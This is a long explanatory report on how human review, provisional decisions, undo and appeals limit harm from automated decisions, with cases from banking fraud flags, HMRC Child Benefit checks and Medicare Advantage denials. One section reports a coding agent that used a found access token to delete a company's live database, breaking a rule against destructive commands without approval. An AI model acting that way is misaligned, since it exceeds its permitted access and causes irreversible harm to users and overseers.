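Single experiments give conflicting results, so it helps to combine them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. The analysis measured differences in standard deviations, which allows comparison between different tasks.

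People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. For decisions, as opposed to tasks such as writing, that shortfall was 0.27. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

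Two of three tests with the same design show the extremes of this pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This weakens the usual case for adding a reviewer, which is that somebody should be able to overrule a powerful system. The more the system outperforms the reviewer, the more likely an overruling is to make things worse.

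Most of these experiments predate today's AI systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But it reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update on generative AI by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

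*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten of them included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people could hardly learn when the AI was reliable. Among studies in which the AI explained its advice, people working with the AI outperformed the better of the human or AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations with feedback, and fell short by 0.31 without it. No study had varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

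If Berger and colleagues are right, the experiments underestimate experienced reviewers, but only those who learn how their cases ended. A nurse can find out the next day whether a caller had a heart attack, but a recruiter almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Recruiters may therefore learn little about the software's mistakes, even after years of experience. The bank could give its analysts this feedback by sharing the results of its random audits.

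### Five hundred and forty-five hours

Even excellent reviewers would need about 545 hours to check the bank's 10,890 flags at three minutes each. Spread evenly over a year, that is roughly a third of one full-time job. A larger bank that handles the same million payments in ten days would need about eight analysts, each working seven hours a day, to review its flags in that time.

Those eight analysts can review 1,120 flags a day, and the model produces an average of 1,089, which leaves 31 reviews to spare. If the number of flags doubles on one payday, 1,058 cases will be left over that evening, and the team will need about 34 working days to clear them. If each account stays frozen until its review, many customers will miss a wage payment or the rent. Staffing for the average day is therefore a mistake when the time to harm is short. A team of nine would clear the same backlog in about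 a week.

A manager under this pressure can hire more analysts, flag fewer payments or give each case less time. Cutting the time is easiest, and nobody outside the team will notice. But three minutes is already too short to call the café owner, which is the analyst's best way to get independent information. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 10,890 flags takes about 2,720 hours.

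A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI agents whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one agent's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. For 10,890 cases, that would be a difference of more than 1,000 reviews. An organisation should measure both the review load and the error rate before it buys a system.

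### Designing a better review

Several designs could help reviewers catch more errors, at very different costs. The hours below are for the bank's 10,890 flags.

| Design | Analyst hours |
|---|---|
| One analyst reviews every flag for three minutes | 545 |
| The same, with one planted test case for every 20 flags | 572 |
| The analyst judges each case before seeing the score, which adds a minute | 726 |
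| Two analysts review every flag separately | 1,089 |
| One analyst reviews only first payments to new payees, for 15 minutes each | 303 |

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI output form an opinion the AI has not influenced. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 percent, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. They switched their answer to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Judging first leaves a record of what the AI changed, which a single judgment made after seeing the AI output cannot provide, but it does not guarantee a good final answer.

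The order in which the AI and the human reviewer give their opinions may matter less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A second analyst, like a second fraud model, adds little if they miss the same cases as the first. If each analyst misses 40 percent of the false flags and their misses are independent, both miss only 16 percent. If the second analyst can see that a colleague has already approved the freeze, that figure could be close to 40 percent. The bank also needs a rule for disagreements. Letting either analyst clear a flag prevents more wrongful freezes but lets more frauds through. A second review is hard to justify for ordinary flags and easier to justify for decisions that nobody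 can undo.

Other AI models can provide an inexpensive second check on AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, all trained in using AI. They received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. Half of the doctors also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. However, because the errors were inserted, the other models had no particular reason to share them. Models often make the same mistakes when errors arise naturally, and a shared mistake could get a green light.

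The bank can plant test errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Suppose it slips 40 invented false flags into an analyst's queue and the analyst clears 28. The estimated catch rate is 70 percent, although with so few tests the true rate could be between about 55 and 82 percent. The bank should plant genuine frauds too, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by clearing everything. The bank can use both kinds of test to estimate *c* and *d*, which determine whether review does any good. The invented cases must look real, and no actual customer's account may depend on them.

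Smaller changes to the review routine are easier to make. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a range instead of a single number, auditing some cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, and requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement. If a bank requires a written explanation only when an analyst refuses a freeze, approving it is quicker. In the hiring experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing applicants were up to 13 percent more likely to choose people who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

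Reviewing fewer cases may help most. Only 1,212 of the bank's flags concern first payments to a new payee, and 59 percent of those are correct, so these cases are uncertain enough for an analyst's judgment to help. The other 9,678 flags are correct only 1.9 percent of the time, so the bank could text those customers instead of freezing their accounts. Spending 15 minutes on each new-payee flag would then take 242 fewer hours than spending three minutes on every flag. Some of the 180 frauds in the larger group would get through if thieves answered the messages, and the bank would have to count those losses.

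If an action cannot be undone, the organisation should review it before it takes effect, even when the system is confident, because abstention does not catch confident mistakes. For example, a health line could have a nurse check every decision to close a call without further care, as well as any rankings the system is uncertain about.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Human review is often a legal requirement as well as good design. Until recently, Britain banned decisions based solely on automated processing if they had legal or similarly significant effects, with limited exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced most of the ban with a duty to provide safeguards. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, says the new test is whether a decision has "meaningful human involvement". The government can name activities that do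 or do not qualify.

Older European guidelines, which still influence British practice, require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Shoosmiths also points to an Austrian ruling that listed evidence of real involvement, including training staff to make their own assessment, routinely scrutinising results and discussing them with the person concerned.

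The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the new test. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's impact assessment, describes the draft as under consultation in spring 2026, so its wording may change. The assessment also reports that only 1 percent of British businesses that handle digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making, partly because many classify their systems as decision support. Among organisations using AI, 84 percent said they checked its outputs, but 67 percent reported significant checking.

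In 2017 the European Union's top court examined a plan to screen air passengers' data and held that a person must re-examine each positive result individually, by non-automated means, before officials act against the passenger. The EU's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

The most practical list is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. It covers all four conditions for a useful review. Job descriptions should state that reviewers may override the system, and reviewers should be able to halt it entirely without fear of reprisal. Each shift should have a maximum workload, and more than one person should independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. The checklist also recommends planted anomalies,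 regular tests of how reviewers decide without the system, and audits of a sample of decisions, such as 10 percent. It is a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance, and gives no trial evidence for its measures.

It also suggests tracking how often reviewers detect errors and override the system. An override rate close to zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and planting errors for reviewers to find is a good way to tell which.

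A review can meet most of these formal tests and still fail. Participants in the University of Washington experiment had the applicants' résumés and about a minute for each qualified applicant, and they were completely free to ignore the AI. Many could truthfully have said they made the decision themselves, but their choices reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly.

### Does review excuse bad systems?

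Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this kind of failure makes oversight rules dangerous as well as weak. People mostly cannot do what the rules expect of them. But because a person is formally in charge, an agency can defend an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable, and the reviewer can be blamed for its errors. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

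Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important than involving a person in each decision. This makes sense for a bank's fraud system because an analyst can change only one account freeze at a time, while the manager who sets the threshold can prevent thousands. But holding the manager accountable at the end of the quarter comes too late to release the café owner's money for Friday's wages.

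There are still good arguments for review. A person can use information the model lacks, such as the café owner's explanation of the new supplier. Wilson and colleagues note that reviewers can also adapt to local circumstances, answer for a decision and give reasons that the person affected can challenge. Accuracy scores measure none of these benefits. The combined experiments also support review where people are better than the AI. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is only a correlation, but it fits a sensible division of work in which the bank's model flags unusual payments and the analyst phones the customers.

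Green's objection is most serious when an organisation uses review to excuse a system it could not otherwise defend. The EDPS shares this concern and says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its developers have fixed it. Applied literally, that rule would forbid the bank's fraud model, since 92 percent of its flags are false. Forbidding the model would be right if its flags froze accounts, because a hurried analyst's review does not make it good enough for that. But the bank could still use the model to choose which payments to examine more closely, as long as this doesn't delay them for long.

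## Provisional decisions, delays and undo

A bank can use a weak fraud model fairly safely if nothing serious happens before someone has checked its flags. One way to ensure this is to make decisions provisional, so that they have only limited or temporary effect until someone confirms them. An error can be corrected in time if the correction takes less time than the harm takes to occur, so an organisation can either delay the harm or speed up the correction.

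### Ways to gain time

| Device | Example | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold before effect | The employer keeps back rejection letters for three days while recruiters check a sample | Harm starts later |
| Extra check in place of a block | The bank texts the customer instead of freezing the account | Most wrong flags end within minutes |
| Partial limit | The bank stops payments to new payees but lets the wages through | Harm starts later |
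| Automatic expiry | A freeze ends after 36 hours unless an analyst renews it | Correction happens even if nobody notices the error |
| Release to a few cases first | The bank tries a new threshold on 1 percent of accounts | A fault harms fewer people before someone finds it |
| Saved prior state | The security software lists an engineer's permissions before removing them | Correction takes less time |
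| Compensating transaction | The bank has a routine ready that resends failed payments and refunds charges | Correction takes less time |

A partial limit would help the café owner a good deal. In the earlier example, an owner who learned of the freeze from the supplier got it corrected after 51 hours, too late to pay the wages. If the bank instead stops only payments to new payees, the wages go out on Friday as usual. The next serious harm comes about a week after the freeze, when the supplier sells the goods to someone else, so the same 51-hour correction is in time. The bank gives up little protection, because a thief gains nothing by paying the café's staff.

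A low place in a triage queue can be provisional too. A health line could move a caller up the queue if no nurse has called back within 20 minutes, so the man with the heart attack doesn't wait two hours. But if there are too few nurses, almost every low ranking will expire, and nurses will end up calling people back in roughly the order they rang.

### When nobody reaches the case

Automatic expiry also affects who bears the losses from a backlog. If a tenth of the freezes end before the bank's analysts reach the accounts, 72 frauds would go through among first payments to new payees, where most flags are correct. At £500 each, these frauds would cost £36,000. About 49 innocent customers would also get their accounts back, which would save at most £9,840.

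Among all other payments, letting freezes expire would let through 18 frauds, costing £9,000, and free about 950 innocent customers, saving up to £190,000. The bank should therefore let freezes expire in this second group. In the first group, it should keep freezes in force and alert a manager when a case has waited too long.

### Access control, step by step

The water company's security software flags an engineer's access when a login looks suspicious or when the engineer has not used a permission for months. The company can respond to a suspicious login in three steps, each harder to undo than the one before.

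1. **Extra identity check.** The software pauses the session and asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a hardware key.
2. **Temporary suspension.** If the engineer fails the check or doesn't answer, the software suspends the account. It also ends any open sessions, since an intruder who has already logged in might otherwise stay connected. It then rings the engineer on a number already on file and notifies the system's owner, here the manager responsible for the pumps, who can vouch for the engineer.
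3. **Removal.** An administrator removes the permissions only after someone has confirmed the problem, and the software saves the old list first.

Each step delays the company in fully shutting out a possible intruder, which can be expensive. Suppose the software flags 1,000 logins a year, 20 by intruders and 980 by employees. Revoking an employee's access costs £150 in lost work. An intruder whom nobody stops does £50,000 of damage, at £1,000 a minute for the first few minutes.

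An identity check takes up to five minutes and costs £1 of an employee's time. One employee in 20 fails it, perhaps because of a lost key, and loses another £50 of work during the suspension. One intruder in ten passes because they have also stolen the second proof.

| Response to a flagged login | Cost to employees | Damage by intruders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke all access at once | £147,000 | £0 | £147,000 |
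| Check identity with the session paused | £3,430 | £100,000 | £103,430 |
| Check identity with the session open | £3,430 | £190,000 | £193,430 |

If the session stays open during the check, the 18 intruders who fail it each have five minutes to copy records, which makes the check more expensive than revoking everyone's access. If the session is paused, only the two intruders who pass do any damage. The company could reduce that damage with a partial limit, such as blocking bulk downloads for a day after any suspicious login. If this cut the damage to £10,000 per intruder, the total would fall to £23,430. These figures are invented, and a pause could cost far more if it interrupted the restart of a pump.

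Unused permissions seldom need such a fast response. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a thief takes over the engineer's account and uses an old permission to do £100,000 of damage. The expected cost of leaving the permission in place is £1,000 a year, or about £82 for a 30-day warning period. If one flagged permission in ten is still needed, and removing a needed one costs £2,000, a warning that prevents all such mistakes saves an average of £200 per flagged permission. On these figures, the company should give notice, but for no more than about 73 days.

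A warning works less well for permissions that people need only in an emergency. An engineer who has not restarted the backup pump for a year may ignore the notice and then need the permission at two in the morning. The company can suspend such a permission instead of deleting it, and let the engineer reactivate it after an identity check. The company also needs to protect the saved list, because an intruder with access to the restore command could get back in.

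Hospitals face the same problem with patient records. When a patient arrives unconscious, a doctor from another department may lack permission to open the file and have no time to request access. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override, often called "break the glass" after the cover on a fire alarm. The doctor gives a reason, the file opens at once, and the software logs the access for someone to review later.

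The override avoids a dangerous delay but increases the risk to privacy. A later review can lead to discipline for someone who opened a neighbour's file out of curiosity, but it can't make that person forget the contents. If staff use the override on every shift because their normal permissions are too narrow, reviewers are unlikely to spot one misuse among thousands of legitimate entries.

The water company could give its engineers a similar override that opens only the pump controller, lasts two hours and alerts the duty manager. It should require more than a password, since an intruder may have the password too.

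### Suspending first or asking first

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, has tried suspending Child Benefit payments both before and after an inquiry. It pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK. To find parents who had moved abroad without telling it, HMRC had the Home Office match its records against airline data. The Home Office returned a list of parents who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The matching did not use machine learning, and HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend payments.

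The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025. In each case, HMRC stopped the payments immediately and gave the family a month to prove that they lived in the UK. By April 2026 it had found 38 percent of the claims ineligible and 59 percent eligible, with 3 percent still open. HMRC had therefore stopped payments to 14,156 families who it later found were entitled to them.

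The true number could be somewhat higher or lower. After complaints, HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claims through. But it also ended payments to people who didn't reply, some of whom may have been living in the UK all along.

Many of the errors came from the travel data, which recorded people who were due to fly even if they didn't. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother whose record showed a flight she never checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis. Simon Pilbrow did travel, on a five-day family holiday to Vienna in 2023, and flew back to Heathrow. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that HMRC told him it had no record of his return, stopped his payments and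 sent him a 12-page form.

In HMRC's 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a parent was still working in the UK, which removed about one match in eight before anyone's payments stopped. For the full launch, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. When it brought back a simpler version in the autumn, it restored payments to 5,327 families, 38 percent of all those it found eligible. HMRC could have avoided stopping these families' payments by checking its own records first.

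HMRC first piloted the process on a few cases, but then changed it, so the pilot's results no longer applied. It also expanded faster than it could learn from families' replies. Families had a month to reply, yet weekly new enquiries rose from 268 in the week of 8 September to 5,240 in the week of 20 October, by which time HMRC already knew it had to act.

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. At the end of December, two months after the last suspensions, about 7 percent of the eligible families (roughly 1,000) still had no decision. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It pointed to the low level of compensation and complaints as evidence about claimants' experience, but families had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation.

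Since March 2026 HMRC has checked for UK employment, then asked the parent and given them at least a month to reply. It suspends payments only if the parent doesn't reply, and then allows another month before making a decision. The relaunch began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how each was handled. HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April.

HMRC's case for suspending payments first rested partly on the pilot, in which 61 percent of enquiries found an ineligible claim. The other 39 percent of families went without money they were owed. Whether to suspend first also depends on the cost of asking first, which is small here. An extra month of benefit for one child costs about £117 at the 2026–27 rate. For the 9,010 claims that HMRC found ineligible, the total is about £1.1 million, or £1.8 million if every family had two children. HMRC estimates that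 it saved £60 million from the same group of enquiries, and it can try to reclaim overpayments.

Asking before stopping a payment suits Child Benefit because a wrong payment costs the state only a little each week. It would not suit a £1,000 transfer to a thief, since the money would be gone before the customer replied.

### Undoing one change without erasing the next

Suspending a payment leaves the claim intact, but other decisions change or delete records. Saving the old version makes those decisions easier to reverse, as long as restoring it doesn't erase later work.

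Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small invented files. An agent edited a file, a colleague then changed it, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A more cautious rule, which restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since, protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place every time.

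The third method was a merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change. It worked in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits affected the same line, and the merge stopped so that a person could decide.

Other kinds of undo failed in similar ways. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. In Git, which programmers use to track changes, a command to undo the latest change removed a colleague's contribution from the project's history instead of the agent's, because the colleague's was more recent. These were a few deliberately chosen tests, and none had two people writing at the same moment. They show that such losses can happen, but not how often.

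The same mistake in access control could create a security hole. Suppose the software wrongly removes the engineer from forty user groups on Monday. On Tuesday the engineer changes teams, and a manager decides the new job doesn't require access to customer records. If an administrator restores all forty memberships on Wednesday, the engineer regains access to those records. The administrator should restore only the permissions the engineer is still supposed to have.

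A compensating transaction leaves the first action on record and adds a second one to offset it. After a wrongful freeze, for example, the bank might refund the charges and resend every failed payment. It also has to account for what has happened since the first action. If the café owner borrowed money on Thursday to pay the staff, resending the wages would pay them twice.

### Deletion by an AI agent

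An AI agent can do damage faster than a person can notice it. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of Jeremy Crane, the company's founder. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that also held the live data, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

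PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to restore it. The agent instead used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands, and the API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent also broke a rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval.

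The 48-hour hold was useless because it covered only one route to deletion. An organisation that relies on a hold needs to list every route to the action, including those that only software uses, and put the hold on all of them.

Railway recovered the data from its disaster backups. Leib reports that this took 30 minutes once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, while the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Most of the delay seems to have come before the right person knew about the problem. The rental companies got their records back, but they had no access to their bookings during the outage. Ordinary users did not have access to this kind of recovery. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

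According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay as deletions on the website. Abdelwahab says the company also delays the deletion of backups. Both changes help only if someone notices the deletion in time. A deletion at six on a Friday evening could go unnoticed until eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later, when the 48-hour delay has already ended.

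### How often agents can undo what they do

There is little data on how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes with software, and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's model Claude judged each action without seeing the whole task. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, and the sample may include tests as well as real work.

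Even if few actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If irreversible actions occurred at random, about a third of tasks with 50 actions would include at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so a company should count them in its own work.

Anthropic also found that experienced users of its coding agent were less likely to approve each action individually but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that edits files, but it comes too late once the agent has sent an email.

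Recovery is unreliable even when agents take only reversible actions. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an agent that operates phone apps, in tests that excluded purchases and messages. The agent had to recover from an error in 12 to 19 percent of test runs, depending on the benchmark, and resumed the task in 70 to 73 percent of those.

Agents with lasting memory are harder to correct, because an error can spread through what they have stored. Suppose the bank's agent notes that the café owner is a suspected fraudster and later includes this in a summary of the account. An analyst lifts the freeze and deletes the note, but the summary remains and could lead the agent to treat the owner's next large payment as suspicious. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on such agents and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It finds that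 research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on repairing it. The survey covers published work, so commercial products may differ.

### Harm during a provisional decision

A provisional decision can reveal information that nobody can take back. When the software notifies the manager responsible for the pumps, the manager learns that the engineer is under suspicion and may remember this after the engineer passes the check. HMRC asked many families for bank statements and letters from their doctors, and restoring their payments did not make that information private again. An organisation can limit the damage by telling as few people as possible and asking for the least intrusive proof first.

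Outside parties may also treat a provisional decision as final. If the bank tells other banks that it has flagged the café owner, one of them may close the owner's account there, and the first bank cannot reopen it. The bank should not share the flag until an analyst has confirmed it, unless the law requires an earlier report.

Finally, a hold does harm while it lasts. If a day's delay to a genuine payment costs the customer £15, the bank's 9,990 false flags would cost customers about £150,000 a day. In the earlier example, a six-day backlog was enough to make holding a payment cost more than releasing it unchecked, so the bank should limit how long it holds payments and record how many holds exceed that limit.

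## Appeal and correction after the decision

Once a bank turns a hold into a confirmed freeze, it normally stops looking for a mistake and leaves the customer to report one. An appeal reverses the decision only if the customer files it and wins, and by then it may be too late to undo the harm. Organisations often still call such decisions reversible because the customer can appeal.

### Five conditions for a useful appeal

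An appeal can put a wrong decision right only if all of these are true:

1. The person learns of the decision and of the AI's part in it.
2. The person understands the reason well enough to answer it.
3. The person can afford the money, time and effort.
4. Someone who is free to disagree with the first result looks at the case afresh.
5. The person wins before the harm becomes permanent.

The AI's part in a decision affects what there is to dispute. A job applicant who thinks a recruiter turned them down may write a better covering letter next time, but if they knew that software had done it, they might ask whether it had misread the dates on their CV.

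At least one condition fails in each of the four running examples.

| Decision | First condition to fail | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Winning in time | The engineer knows at once, but with no administrator on call, restoring access takes six hours and the water tank runs low in three |
| Fraud | Understanding the reason | The bank says only that it is reviewing the account, partly to avoid helping thieves, so the café owner does not know that the supplier's invoice might settle the matter |
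| Hiring | Learning of the AI's part | The rejection email does not mention software |
| Triage | Learning of the decision | The caller hears that a nurse will ring back, not that software has ranked him low |

Suppose each of the five conditions holds for 80 percent of wrong decisions, independently of the others. All five then hold for only 33 percent (0.8^5). Making one condition always hold, for instance by appointing a completely independent panel, raises that to 41 percent. In practice the failures overlap, because someone who cannot follow the letter may also be unable to pay for advice. More appeals therefore succeed than in this calculation, but the same people repeatedly miss out.

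The time an appeal takes is enough to stop many reasonable appeals. If an appeal takes an afternoon on the telephone, and a customer values that time at £60 and has an even chance of winning, appealing makes sense only when it could recover more than £120. Customers will rationally accept smaller errors, even if those errors add up to a large sum across all customers.

### Appeals that suspend the decision

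Some appeals stop a decision from taking effect until someone rules on them, which lawyers call suspensive effect, while others leave it in force. This difference can matter more than the quality of the review. In a lawsuit over nursing care, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) treats harm as irreparable if it "cannot be remedied by later payment of the benefits requested". In an earlier case, where benefits continued during the appeal, the same court found no irreparable harm.

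Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer wants to end a patient's nursing care, which costs $400 a day, and an appeal takes five days. Continuing the care during the appeal wastes $2,000 if the insurer was right. If the insurer was wrong, it owed the care anyway, and stopping would have done the patient $10,000 of harm. With *w* as the chance that the insurer was wrong, continuing is better when 10,000*w* is greater than 2,000(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 17 percent. Continuing care during appeals also gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal, and a longer queue raises the cost of continuing.

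Suspending a decision during an appeal helps people who stand to lose something they already have. Suspending a refusal does nothing for a patient still waiting for a nursing place, who needs temporary approval instead. A rejected job applicant would need the employer to keep a post open. In fraud and access control, automatic suspension would be dangerous because a thief could regain the account by appealing. The bank should therefore suspend only the part of the freeze that does the most harm, such as the block on wages.

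### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The largest recent body of data on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the health cover that older and disabled Americans would otherwise get directly from the government. For many services, the insurers require prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment. Some use AI to review requests, but the published figures do not separate those decisions from the rest.

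*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures for the six largest insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines nursing-facility admissions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the inspector general's results for two costlier kinds of care after a hospital stay.

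| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Standard requests to the six largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The 2025 figure covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's enrolment, so the first two rows do not show that appeals became less successful.

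In Medicare Advantage, patients first appeal to the insurer that denied the request. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this makes insurers check their denials more carefully at the first stage. That may help explain why 67 percent of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, but only 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither Medicaid managed care nor the marketplace has automatic independent review. The three programmes differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

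Winning an appeal also takes time. According to KFF, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five to six days. A patient recovering from a stroke may spend those days in a hospital bed without intensive rehabilitation, and may have to pay a daily charge for the bed.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

An 80 percent reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so it does not show that 80 percent of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 requests, patients appeal 10 percent of the denials, and 80 percent of those appeals succeed. If every appeal reaches the right result, 8,000 of the appealed denials were wrong and 2,000 were right. The appeals do not directly show how many of the other 90,000 were wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 8,000 to 98,000.

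In general, if people appeal a share *a* of decisions and a share *r* of the appeals succeed, the share of all decisions that were wrong lies between:

*ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*)

For all Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the range is about 9 to 98 percent. The true figure might be well below 81 percent, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But the patients with the strongest cases may also be too ill to appeal, which would raise the figure.

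Even the lower limit depends on appeals reaching the right result. KFF notes that a request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, in which case the denial could have been reasonable on the evidence available. An insurer may also concede an appeal to protect its public quality rating, which suffers if the independent reviewer disagrees with a denial. If it expects few appeals, it may find it cheaper to concede most of them. This could account for part of the 95 percent success rate for nursing facilities. It would not make the original denials any more acceptable, since the insurer would be relying on most people not to appeal.

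To narrow the range, the insurer has to examine denials that nobody appealed. Suppose clinicians spend a few weeks reviewing a random 300 of the 90,000 and find 60 wrong. That suggests about 18,000 errors among the unappealed denials and 26,000 in total. The plausible range for the total would be roughly 22,000 to 30,000, which is 8,000 wide instead of 90,000.

A reversal rate is also a poor target. If the insurer simplifies its appeal form, the number of appeals might double to 20,000. If 40 percent of the additional appeals succeed, the overall reversal rate falls from 80 to 60 percent. The insurer's denials are no better than before, but 4,000 more patients have had a denial corrected. An organisation should publish the numbers of decisions, appeals and reversals, and how long each reversal took.

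### The nH Predict lawsuit

The same confusion surrounds the best-known lawsuit about AI and Medicare Advantage. Patients and the families of patients who have died are suing UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in the programme, over nH Predict, a tool developed by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

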